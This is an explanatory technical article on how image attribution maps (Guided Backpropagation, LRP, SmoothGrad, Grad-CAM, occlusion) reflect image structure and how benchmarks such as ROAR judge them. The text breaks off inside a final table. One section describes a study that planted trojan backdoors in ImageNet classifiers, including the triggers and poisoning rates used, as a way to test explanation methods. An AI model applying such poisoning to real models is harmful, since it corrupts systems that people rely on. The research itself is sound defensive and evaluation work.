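Small filters are essential because a patch with few pixels can be reconstructed from few filters. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat on a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise on a fully connected network, where every hidden unit is connected to every pixel. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network gave a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

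After training, a network's filters no longer point in every direction. The first layer mostly responds to edges, so flat patches activate it little and disappear from the map. Later layers drop more of the background, leaving a partial reconstruction of the image made mostly of edges. Nie and colleagues found that these maps look very similar at first glance to the output of a simple edge detector, but the detector kept background edges that Guided Backpropagation had removed.

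The Guided Backpropagation map therefore retains information about which patches get through the convolutional layers. This may explain why the method could highlight the espresso and drop the baboon in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment, since fine-tuning can train those layers to ignore one kind of object. The method loses most of the information about later layers. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the maps hardly changed. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

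The best-known evidence against the method also needs correcting. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The claim that these maps hardly change even on a fully random network is therefore unreliable. According to Nie and colleagues, the maps should change from showing the edges of the main object to showing a fuller copy of the photograph. The finding that the maps are insensitive to late layers does hold up, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with their own code.

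### Relevance rules that forget the last layers

Several versions of LRP lose information from the network's final layers for a different reason. The popular α1β0 rule, also called the z⁺ rule, passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

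Suppose every layer has two units and splits relevance in the same way:

```
0.75  0.25
0.25  0.75
```

If the class "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1), one layer turns these into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The difference halves at each layer, and after five layers the vectors are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). After ten, no viewer could tell the two maps apart. Now allow negative entries:

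```
 1.5  -0.5
-0.5   1.5
```

The columns still add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. But the difference between cat and dog now doubles at each layer.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They started with two random relevance vectors at the end of a network, passed both backwards, and calculated the cosine similarity between them along the way. For most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the α1β0 maps of the same photograph were almost identical for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

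| Rule | Does it converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, necessarily, because they use only positive contributions |
| LRP α2β1 | Yes, in the experiments, although it includes some negative relevance |
| LRP α5β4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps are noisy |
| LRP-z, the simplest version | No |
| DeepLIFT | No, because positive and negative relevance affect each other |
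| Composite LRP, with LRP-z in the fully connected layers and αβ rules in the convolutional ones | Partly |

LRP-z avoids this convergence because it keeps contributions of both signs. But in ordinary ReLU networks it is the same as gradient × input, so the photograph enters the map through multiplication. Composite LRP does respond when the last layers of VGG-16 change, but Sixt and colleagues found that these layers could only make whole areas of the map brighter or darker, not change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, even composite LRP converged across the whole image. The network's last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, which is small enough for a few 3 × 3 filters to mix together.

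A converged map still depends on the image and on the early layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that such a map can be enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where low-level features are predictive and the image contains no competing object. It can't explain why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog", because that choice depends on the last layer.

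Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that LRP α1β0 and Guided Backpropagation fail because both discard negative terms in the backward pass, which pulls the signal at each layer towards that layer's activations and eventually towards the image. Their version of Nie and colleagues' theorem requires only that the filters' directions be evenly distributed, whether or not the weights are Gaussian. In their tests on VGG-16, non-Gaussian filters that met this condition reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while filters that favoured some directions did clearly worse.

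Binder and colleagues had proposed that maps survive randomisation because the strongest activations stay influential. Zheng and colleagues also tested this rival explanation, making maps from only the strongest 10% of active units in a layer and then from only the weakest 10%. In the higher layers the two maps were practically the same, which counts against the proposal for these methods.

To challenge Sixt and colleagues, other researchers deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. This shows that the maps are sensitive to some changes in those layers. It is a weaker objection to the convergence theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles to each other, and deleting so many weights is likely to produce both.

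Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a map is better read as the part of the image that gets through the network than as a set of importance scores. They fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 classifier of small photographs as input images. When the network's output for the map was close to its output for the original photograph, its original answer was more likely to be right. The maps therefore retain some information about the network's processing, but a viewer could not get it by looking at where the bright areas are.

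### Superpixels, smoothing and enlargement

In the cases so far, the structure of the image enters the map through the calculation of the scores. Choices made before or after that calculation also shape the map, and they can make almost any set of scores look like an object.

The patches that LIME hides usually come from a segmentation program. Without using the classifier, the program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into **superpixels**, whose borders tend to follow the edges in the photograph. LIME then gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If one superpixel covers a bird's head, a high score there produces a neat outline of the head, even if the score was drawn at random. The scores depend on the classifier's behaviour and can be informative about it, but the outlines carry no information about the classifier. Occlusion with a sliding grey square avoids these outlines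 but produces blurry maps.

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score over noisy copies of the image. It does not blur the map, which would mix the scores of neighbouring pixels. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so SmoothGrad returns the weights unchanged and adds no image structure. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes SmoothGrad's output as approximately the ordinary gradient plus terms from higher derivatives. That description suits smooth networks better than ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

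How SmoothGrad changes a map's appearance depends on the attribution method it is applied to. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the technique made maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation more visually coherent. Maps from both methods already contain the structure of the photograph, and averaging preserves that structure while cancelling the noise. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which averages over about 50 noisy copies, says it is uncertain whether such noise "encodes real features of the learned model".

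Enlargement matters most for Grad-CAM. If a network's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The usual bilinear enlargement fades each cell into its neighbours, so a single bright cell becomes a soft patch about 64 pixels across, more than a quarter of the picture's width. On a photograph with one large object near the middle, such a patch is quite likely to land on the object. The network determines roughly where the patch is, but the patch's rounded shape comes from the interpolation.

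Display software usually also rescales each map so that its scores run from 0 to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret do this in their own method, FullGrad, after taking absolute values and before enlarging the map. Rescaling hides how strong the evidence was, because a map whose highest score was 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose highest score was 10. A map from a network that hardly responds to the image can therefore look as strong as any other.

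### Gradients that describe the data instead of the decision

Even an accurate gradient of a class score can mislead, because a class score alone doesn't determine the network's decision. A classifier turns its scores, called **logits**, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class i | x) = exp(Sᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ(x))

Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this quantity can be any function g(x) of the image, which adds ∇g to every logit's gradient without changing the predictions.

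If a classifier has two logits, S₁ = 2x₁ and S₂ = x₁, then the second input, x₂, has no effect, and the gradient of S₁ is (2, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the gradient of S₁ (2, 5), so the map now shows x₂ as the more important input. By adding a suitable function of the input to every logit, someone could make the gradient map of any classifier show any picture they liked without changing its probabilities.

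Ordinary training doesn't add such a function on purpose, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradient maps look sensible. They observed that the logits also define an implicit model of the images. If every class is equally common, exp(Sᵢ(x)) is proportional to this model's probability density for image x within class i. The gradient of the logit shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of class i according to the model. They proposed that gradient maps look good when the implicit model is close to the real distribution of images.

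To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with a score-matching term that brings the implicit model closer to the data, another with a term that pushes it away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. To check the implicit models, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class in the resulting images.

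| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The clarity of the gradient maps followed the last column. The maps were clearest for the networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the one trained with anti-score-matching, even though that network classified images more accurately than the score-matched one. So the clarity of a gradient map is a poor guide to the network's accuracy.

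Srinivas and Fleuret then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured the standard network's accuracy on what was left. The standard network was more accurate when the ranking came from the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when it came from its own. It would be odd for other networks' gradients to explain the standard network better than its own do, unless the test mostly rewards finding the object. Srinivas and Fleuret did not include an edge filter or a central blob for comparison, which could have shown how much of the advantage came from finding the object.

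These experiments support the idea that a good implicit model makes gradients look better, but they don't explain why standard training produces one. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) offers a partial explanation for robust networks, meaning networks trained to resist small changes to the input. If a network reacts less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image, its gradients will mostly point towards realistic images. In their experiments, the more a network had this property, the more its gradients resembled those of a generative model.

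The problem affects any method that starts from a single logit, including the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, as well as occlusion and deletion tests that measure the change in a logit. The gradient describes something in the network, but that may be its implicit model of what birds look like, which need not be what separates a junco from a sparrow. A developer can avoid this particular ambiguity by applying the method to the difference between two logits, or to the log of the predicted probability, because any function added equally to all the logits cancels. In the example above, the gradient of S₁ − S₂ is (1, 0) both before and after the change.

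## Edge filters as competitors in two benchmarks

An attribution map full of image structure could still give its highest scores to the pixels that matter to the network. Two groups tested this by scoring an edge filter alongside the attribution methods. One group deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy a retrained network lost. The other added a patch that makes a classifier err, so they knew which region a map should mark.

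### Deleting pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a confound in the ordinary deletion test using ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information remained, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

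Their alternative is remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They train a classifier and make an attribution map for every training and test image. They replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Then they train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking of the pixels. They trained five networks for each combination of method and deletion level, on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species).

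There were two controls. One ranked the pixels at random, and the other used the Sobel filter, so that the strongest edges went first. These are the accuracies after 90% of the pixels had gone, where lower is better for the method:

| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random order | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
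| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random at every deletion level, and no better than the Sobel filter. Their full results mostly support this, with exceptions. When they deleted only the top 10% of pixels, Guided Backpropagation beat both controls on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The advantage is small, but the top tenth is also the part of a heatmap that people notice most.

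Averaging helped only in some forms. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averaged the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, made the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies. Both did far better than either control for all three methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two variants tended to delete whole objects, but they could not explain why they worked so well.

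### The effect of negative scores

The three basic methods did worse than random deletion partly because of how the benchmark treated signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which put strongly negative pixels at the bottom. If five pixels have gradients of 5, 1, 0, −1 and −5, deleting the top four leaves the last one, which affects the output as much as the first. This would explain why the three methods fell further behind random deletion as the number of deleted pixels grew.

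A companion experiment supports this explanation. Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, so high accuracy indicated a good ranking. On ImageNet, accuracy was 67.63% when only the top 10% of pixels by gradient remained, and 66.75% when only the bottom 10% remained, as in the ordinary test at its highest deletion level. A random 10% gave about 63.5%, so both ends of the gradient ranking were more useful than random pixels. When only the top 10% remained, all three basic methods beat both controls on every dataset. The researchers gave the companion experiment little weight because it separated the methods poorly.

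They also tried squaring the scores without averaging, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores sign. The three methods then did slightly better than random. So the claim that these methods are worse than random holds for signed rankings, and a developer who displays absolute values has a somewhat better map than the main result suggests. Squaring alone improves the methods much less than SmoothGrad-Squared does.

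Signs can't be the whole explanation, because the Sobel filter ranks pixels by edge strength and its results have the same symmetry. Keeping the 10% of pixels with the strongest edges gave 65.79% on ImageNet, and keeping the flattest 10% gave 65.94%. Flat patches of sky and wall are unlikely to be as informative as edges, so a more likely reason for the similar scores is that the positions of the remaining pixels reveal what was in the photograph.

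### What the holes reveal

If an attribution map traces a bird, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that a network shown only which pixels were missing reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

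This leak counts against any method whose map follows the shape of the object, because accuracy stays high after the deletion. Random deletion leaks nothing, so comparing the Sobel filter and Guided Backpropagation with random order is unfair to both. Comparing the two with each other is fairer, since both trace outlines, and Guided Backpropagation still did worse than the Sobel filter when 90% of the pixels were deleted.

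The 2022 paper proposes a repair called ROAD (remove and debias), which doesn't require retraining. It fills each deleted pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, making the holes hard for a network to detect. Some leakage is unavoidable, according to the paper, because the holes and the remaining pixels both depend on the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another repair, Eval-X, which trains a single network on images where each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. The holes in these images are unrelated to the class, so using them wouldn't help the network predict it.

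ROAR also has a bias toward blurry maps, which the first repair does not remove. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data. Such a change cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attributed the improvement to blurring, and found the same bias on three image datasets and with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a consistent result on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Its own method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing the method's maps nearly eliminated the difference.

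The preference makes sense because a retrained network can reconstruct one missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large solid hole. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad delete whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of their maps. A blurred edge map or a central blob would also cut solid holes, so either would have been a harder control to beat than the thin lines of a Sobel filter. Hooker and colleagues included neither, so we don't know how much of the large margin would remain against them.

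Retraining also changes the question. Hooker and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,  y = 1 if z > 0

Here z determines the label y, and only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features carry information about the label. All 16 contain the shared noise η, in amounts given by d, and each also has its own noise ε. The researchers deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

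But the original model did use those 12 features. They contain the shared noise, so the best linear model uses them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. They have no association with the label, but they help a model remove noise from the features that do. Deletion without retraining correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features, and retraining showed that a different model could manage without them. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative about the label, so a method can do badly on it and still correctly identify what the original network relied on.

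### A planted patch with a known position

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a fault in an ImageNet classifier, which avoided both deletion and retraining. They continued the classifier's training for two passes through the data, inserting a small picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 images and changing that image's label. This created a **trojan**, a hidden rule that makes the network misclassify images containing a particular trigger. A smiley emoji made the network label 95.8% of test images as bullfrogs, and a green star made it label 98% of wallets as orangutans. The classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped by only 2.9 percentage points.

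Because the patch causes the error, a faithful map for the wrong answer should mark the patch. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library, and an edge detector, to 100 images with patches, using trojaned versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They then calculated the pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

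Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, did not beat it on average. The plain gradient was the only one of the ten gradient-based methods to outscore the edge detector on average, compared with five of the six methods that change the input and measure the output.

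Trojans are unusually easy to find because networks learn a very strong link between trigger and answer. Casper and colleagues point out that real faults may be harder to find. They also warn against treating failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is worthless.

### How the scoring could have changed the result

The edge detector was a weak baseline. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, and the researchers blurred its borders so that the network could not simply learn to react to a sharp square outline. The blur also removed the outline that an edge detector would have marked most brightly, so the detector could rank the patch above the rest of the photograph only if the picture inside had stronger edges. A method therefore looks bad if it fails to beat this baseline, and it achieves little by beating it narrowly.

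However, the correlation also penalises maps that are correct but sparse. The patch covers a fraction p of the image, about 8%. Suppose a map marks a fraction q of the patch's pixels equally brightly and marks nothing outside it. The correlation is then

r = √(q(1 − p) / (1 − pq))

For q = 0.1, r is only 0.30 even though every marked pixel is in the right place, but a blob that covers the patch and an equal area around it scores 0.67. Networks may well rely on a few details of a trigger, such as the eyes of the smiley, and a method that found only those details would score low on this measure. The measure suits occlusion, which produces solid blocks.

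The signs of the scores also affect the correlation, because the maps ran from −1 to 1 while the mask had only zeros and ones. A map that scores half of the patch's pixels 1, the other half −1, and everything else 0 identifies the patch perfectly, but its correlation with the mask is zero. Taking absolute values would raise the correlation to 1. In Captum, the plain gradient method returns absolute values by default, whereas Integrated Gradients and gradient × input return signed values. That may be why the plain gradient was the only gradient-based method to beat the edge detector.

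The choice between signed and absolute scores can affect benchmark results. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared the two on three image datasets in another benchmark with planted triggers, *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Taking absolute values improved the gradient-based methods on all three datasets but made little difference to Grad-CAM. The effect on Integrated Gradients and related methods varied with the brightness of the images. Casper and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence of how the methods perform with their default settings, but weaker evidence of what the maps contain.

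### Other tests with known answers

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, also replaces the correlation with an intervention. They have the clean original of every image with a trigger, so they replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the same pixels from the original and check whether the network stops giving the wrong answer. This leaves no grey holes in the image, and the restored pixels carry little information about the wrong class. They also measured how much of the trigger the top-ranked pixels covered.

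Of the nine methods they tested, those based on gradients and integrated gradients generally did better than those based on Grad-CAM. But they left out occlusion and LIME as unreliable and computationally demanding, and the main comparison has no edge filter, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute the top of Casper and colleagues' ranking.

When Yang and colleagues made the trigger more visible, the methods did not become better at locating it. An edge filter should improve, because a more visible trigger has stronger edges. The tested methods were therefore probably not just marking whatever stood out visually, at least on networks with this kind of fault.

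Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled the network's reasoning through its training data. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images containing some combination of a white letter, a large box and a small box. The label depends on one object in the simple tasks, such as the large box, and on several in the complex tasks. For example, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is too, and otherwise it depends on the letter. The researchers tested the trained network on every combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the rule. They then counted a saliency map as a success if more than half of it fell on the objects the label depended on.

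On the simple tasks, most methods succeeded on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the related deconvolution method. On the complex tasks, with one exception, no method succeeded for every combination of objects. Integrated Gradients, one of the best performers, highlighted nearly every object in the image whatever rule the network had learned, so a user could not work out the rule from its maps.

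An edge filter would also highlight every object here, and Kim and colleagues included one as a baseline. It could appear to succeed on the simple tasks. If the large box is the only object in an image, all the edges belong to it. If the small box is also present, the large box's outline is 40 pixels long and the small box's is 16, so about 70% of an edge map would fall on the large box, which is enough to pass. The filter would do worse as more objects appeared, as the attribution methods did. A high average on the simple tasks is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and images that contain both a relevant object and a more prominent irrelevant one are a better test.

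In *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), the edge filters benefited less from a plain background because the images mix T-shaped and L-shaped blocks with noise or photographs. The shapes determine the label. The benchmark compared 16 attribution methods with a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter, random scores and the unaltered image. Popular methods often did not perform significantly better than random scores or the edge filters. However, the benchmark counts importance assigned to suppressor variables as an error, even if the network uses them. Like ROAR, it tests whether a map shows informative features, which is only partly a test of faithfulness.

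Some later studies have kept the edge filters as competitors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) includes Sobel and Laplace filters among its 11 methods because edge filters had outperformed more advanced methods in earlier tests with suppressor variables. Others, such as *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), have dropped them. That study used 8 × 8 versions of the XAI-TRIS images, with random scores as its only control. When the shape moved around the image, Integrated Gradients' overlap with the correct pixels was 0.540, compared with 0.061 for random scores. When the shape multiplied the background noise, the overlap was 0.048, slightly below the random score of 0.060.

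Katakam also tried using one fixed map for every image, made by averaging squared gradients over the training set. On rendered scenes of geometric objects, this map overlapped with the relevant objects more than Integrated Gradients did (0.149 versus 0.109). A fixed map can't explain why the network treated one scene differently from another, so a method can score well on overlap without explaining any individual decision.

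### Why occlusion may do better

Occlusion scores a region by how much the output changes when that region is covered, so sharp edges alone can't produce a high score. Covering the smiley with a grey square removes the trigger, and the probability of "bullfrog" drops sharply, whereas covering a sharp-edged tree in the background hardly changes it. Gradient methods instead extrapolate from tiny changes in pixel values, which may hardly affect the output of a network that is already certain of "bullfrog".

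KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, also intervenes by hiding parts of the input, but on average it did not beat Casper and colleagues' edge detector. The size of the hidden parts probably matters. Covering a few pixels of a large trigger may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, while a bigger square disables the trigger at once.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from a test with more controls. It examines a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. The test compares attribution methods with random scores, an edge map and a central blob, and checks whether deleting the highlighted region changes the network's output more than deleting a random region. It covers both photographs with a local AI edit and fully generated ones.

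Methods that perturb the input did best on both kinds of photograph. Neither the edge map nor the blob did significantly better than random, and the blob did worse than random on generated photographs. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either kind. But when the researchers scored the maps by how well they located the edited region, the central blob matched the best attribution method. A control that doesn't use the network can therefore match the best map at locating the object and still fail a test that measures an effect on the network.

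Perturbation methods succeed in this test partly because they use the same procedure as the test, removing regions and recording the change. Casper and colleagues' benchmark avoids this circularity by comparing maps with the position of the patch, but its correlation favours solid blocks. The two results support each other because they have different weaknesses.

Kuturin and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the network. An earlier version of their detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no method did better than random on it. When the evidence barely affects a network's output, deleting it changes little, so the test can't show which methods find it.

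Casper and colleagues note that occlusion, too, has weaknesses: it struggles with small features, large features and sets of features. If an image contains two smileys and either is enough to trigger the error, covering one changes nothing, so both get a score near zero. The grey square can also affect the prediction itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly as random regions were removed, while a small vision transformer kept its predictions even after losing large parts of the image. On a network like the ResNet, part of an occlusion map may therefore reflect the model's response to the covering. Filling the region with plausible content, or with pixels from a clean original where one exists, reduces this problem. Occlusion is also slow. Kuturin and colleagues needed 44.9 seconds per map, compared with 12.4 for their own region-based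 method.

All of these methods also need an image that contains the cause of the error. A developer who has never seen the smiley patch has no such image and must search for the trigger in another way. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judged that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in a US government research programme on trojans. This method works backwards from the network to reconstruct the trigger.

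## A watermark experiment that separates salience from what the model learned

A planted patch shows whether an attribution map can find a known fault. To learn whether the map marks the patch because of the fault, researchers also need maps of the same images from networks without the fault. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with watermarks and used it to question one of the best-known successes of attribution maps.

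### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that computes a statistical summary of small image patches and passes it to a linear classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already used LRP to compare the same two kinds of model.

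The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, but on one horse photograph the neural network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

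Besides computing the map, they tested both models on edited images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable.

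*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) relied more heavily on the map. It trained a VGG-16 network on the same benchmark, found high relevance on the watermark in a horse photograph, and took this as confirmation of the shortcut. That inference works only if the map would not also highlight the watermark for a network that ignored it.

Clark and colleagues tested this assumption, but their experiment does not replicate the horse case. They copied the αβ settings for LRP that had been used on the neural network, whose map did not mark the tag, but they describe these as the settings that exposed it. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the ε rule and a "flat" rule, which spreads relevance evenly over the patch behind each feature.

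### Three training sets and one score

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, each 128 pixels wide. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it didn't help distinguish cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

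They tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), multiplied by 100. This is the percent chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing would give 50.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
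| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Someone who looked only for the watermark would score 80 on the confounded data. The networks trained on those data clearly combined the watermark with the animal's appearance, because their score fell by 13 points once the watermark stopped being informative.

For each attribution map, the researchers then calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

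RIW = average |score| over the watermark's pixels / average |score| over all pixels

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark gets 12% of the total importance, and an RIW of 2 means 24%. If a map assigned all its importance to the watermark, the RIW would be 8.3. Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and calculated the RIW of both so that they could compare the same area with and without the watermark.

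The experiment used five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which is related to Guided Backpropagation. Gradient SHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the image. The model-independent controls were the Laplace filter and the photograph itself, treated as an attribution map.

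### Suppressors and the rival hypotheses

A high score on the watermark could have several causes. The most subtle is suppression, in which a feature unrelated to the answer helps a model to cancel noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives a minimal example with a signal s and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d,  so s = x₁ − x₂

If the signal s is 3 and the disturbance is 5, the model receives x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 5 and subtracts to recover s. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. A watermark could have the same role. If it covers both a dog's ear and a patch of plain wall, a network could estimate the watermark's brightness from the wall and subtract it from the ear.

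Researchers disagree about whether a map should mark x₂. A faithful map should, because the model's output depends on it. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods crediting suppressors can't show a developer which features are associated with the answer, so they can't help find confounding. A developer who mistook a suppressor for a shortcut and removed it would make the model worse.

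However, *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that association with the answer is too narrow a test of importance. It describes suppression as collider bias, a statistical link between two causes that appears once we know their common effect. In the example, s and d are unrelated until we know that x₁ = 8. Then we can infer from d = 5 that s = 3. So x₂ is needed to work out s from x₁, even though it is useless alone.

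Clark and colleagues derived different predictions from four hypotheses about what drives the scores, but allowed that the scores might have another cause or a mixture of causes.

| Main driver | Prediction for the watermarked area |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Much higher RIW after confounded training than after balanced training or training without watermarks |
| Suppression | Much higher RIW after balanced training than after training without watermarks |
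| Novelty | High RIW only on watermarked images, and only for networks trained without watermarks |
| Salience | High RIW on every watermarked image, with little difference between networks |

They also predicted that if the RIW reflected informativeness, it should be high on unmarked images too, because the watermark was always in the same place and its absence was as good a clue as its presence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also point out that a model can legitimately use the absence of a mark. But this prediction doesn't suit Integrated Gradients, which explains the difference between the image and a black baseline. The baseline has no watermark either, so the method should give the area little credit when the watermark is missing.

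### What the scores showed

These are the average RIW values on watermarked images, with cats and dogs weighted equally:

| Map | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
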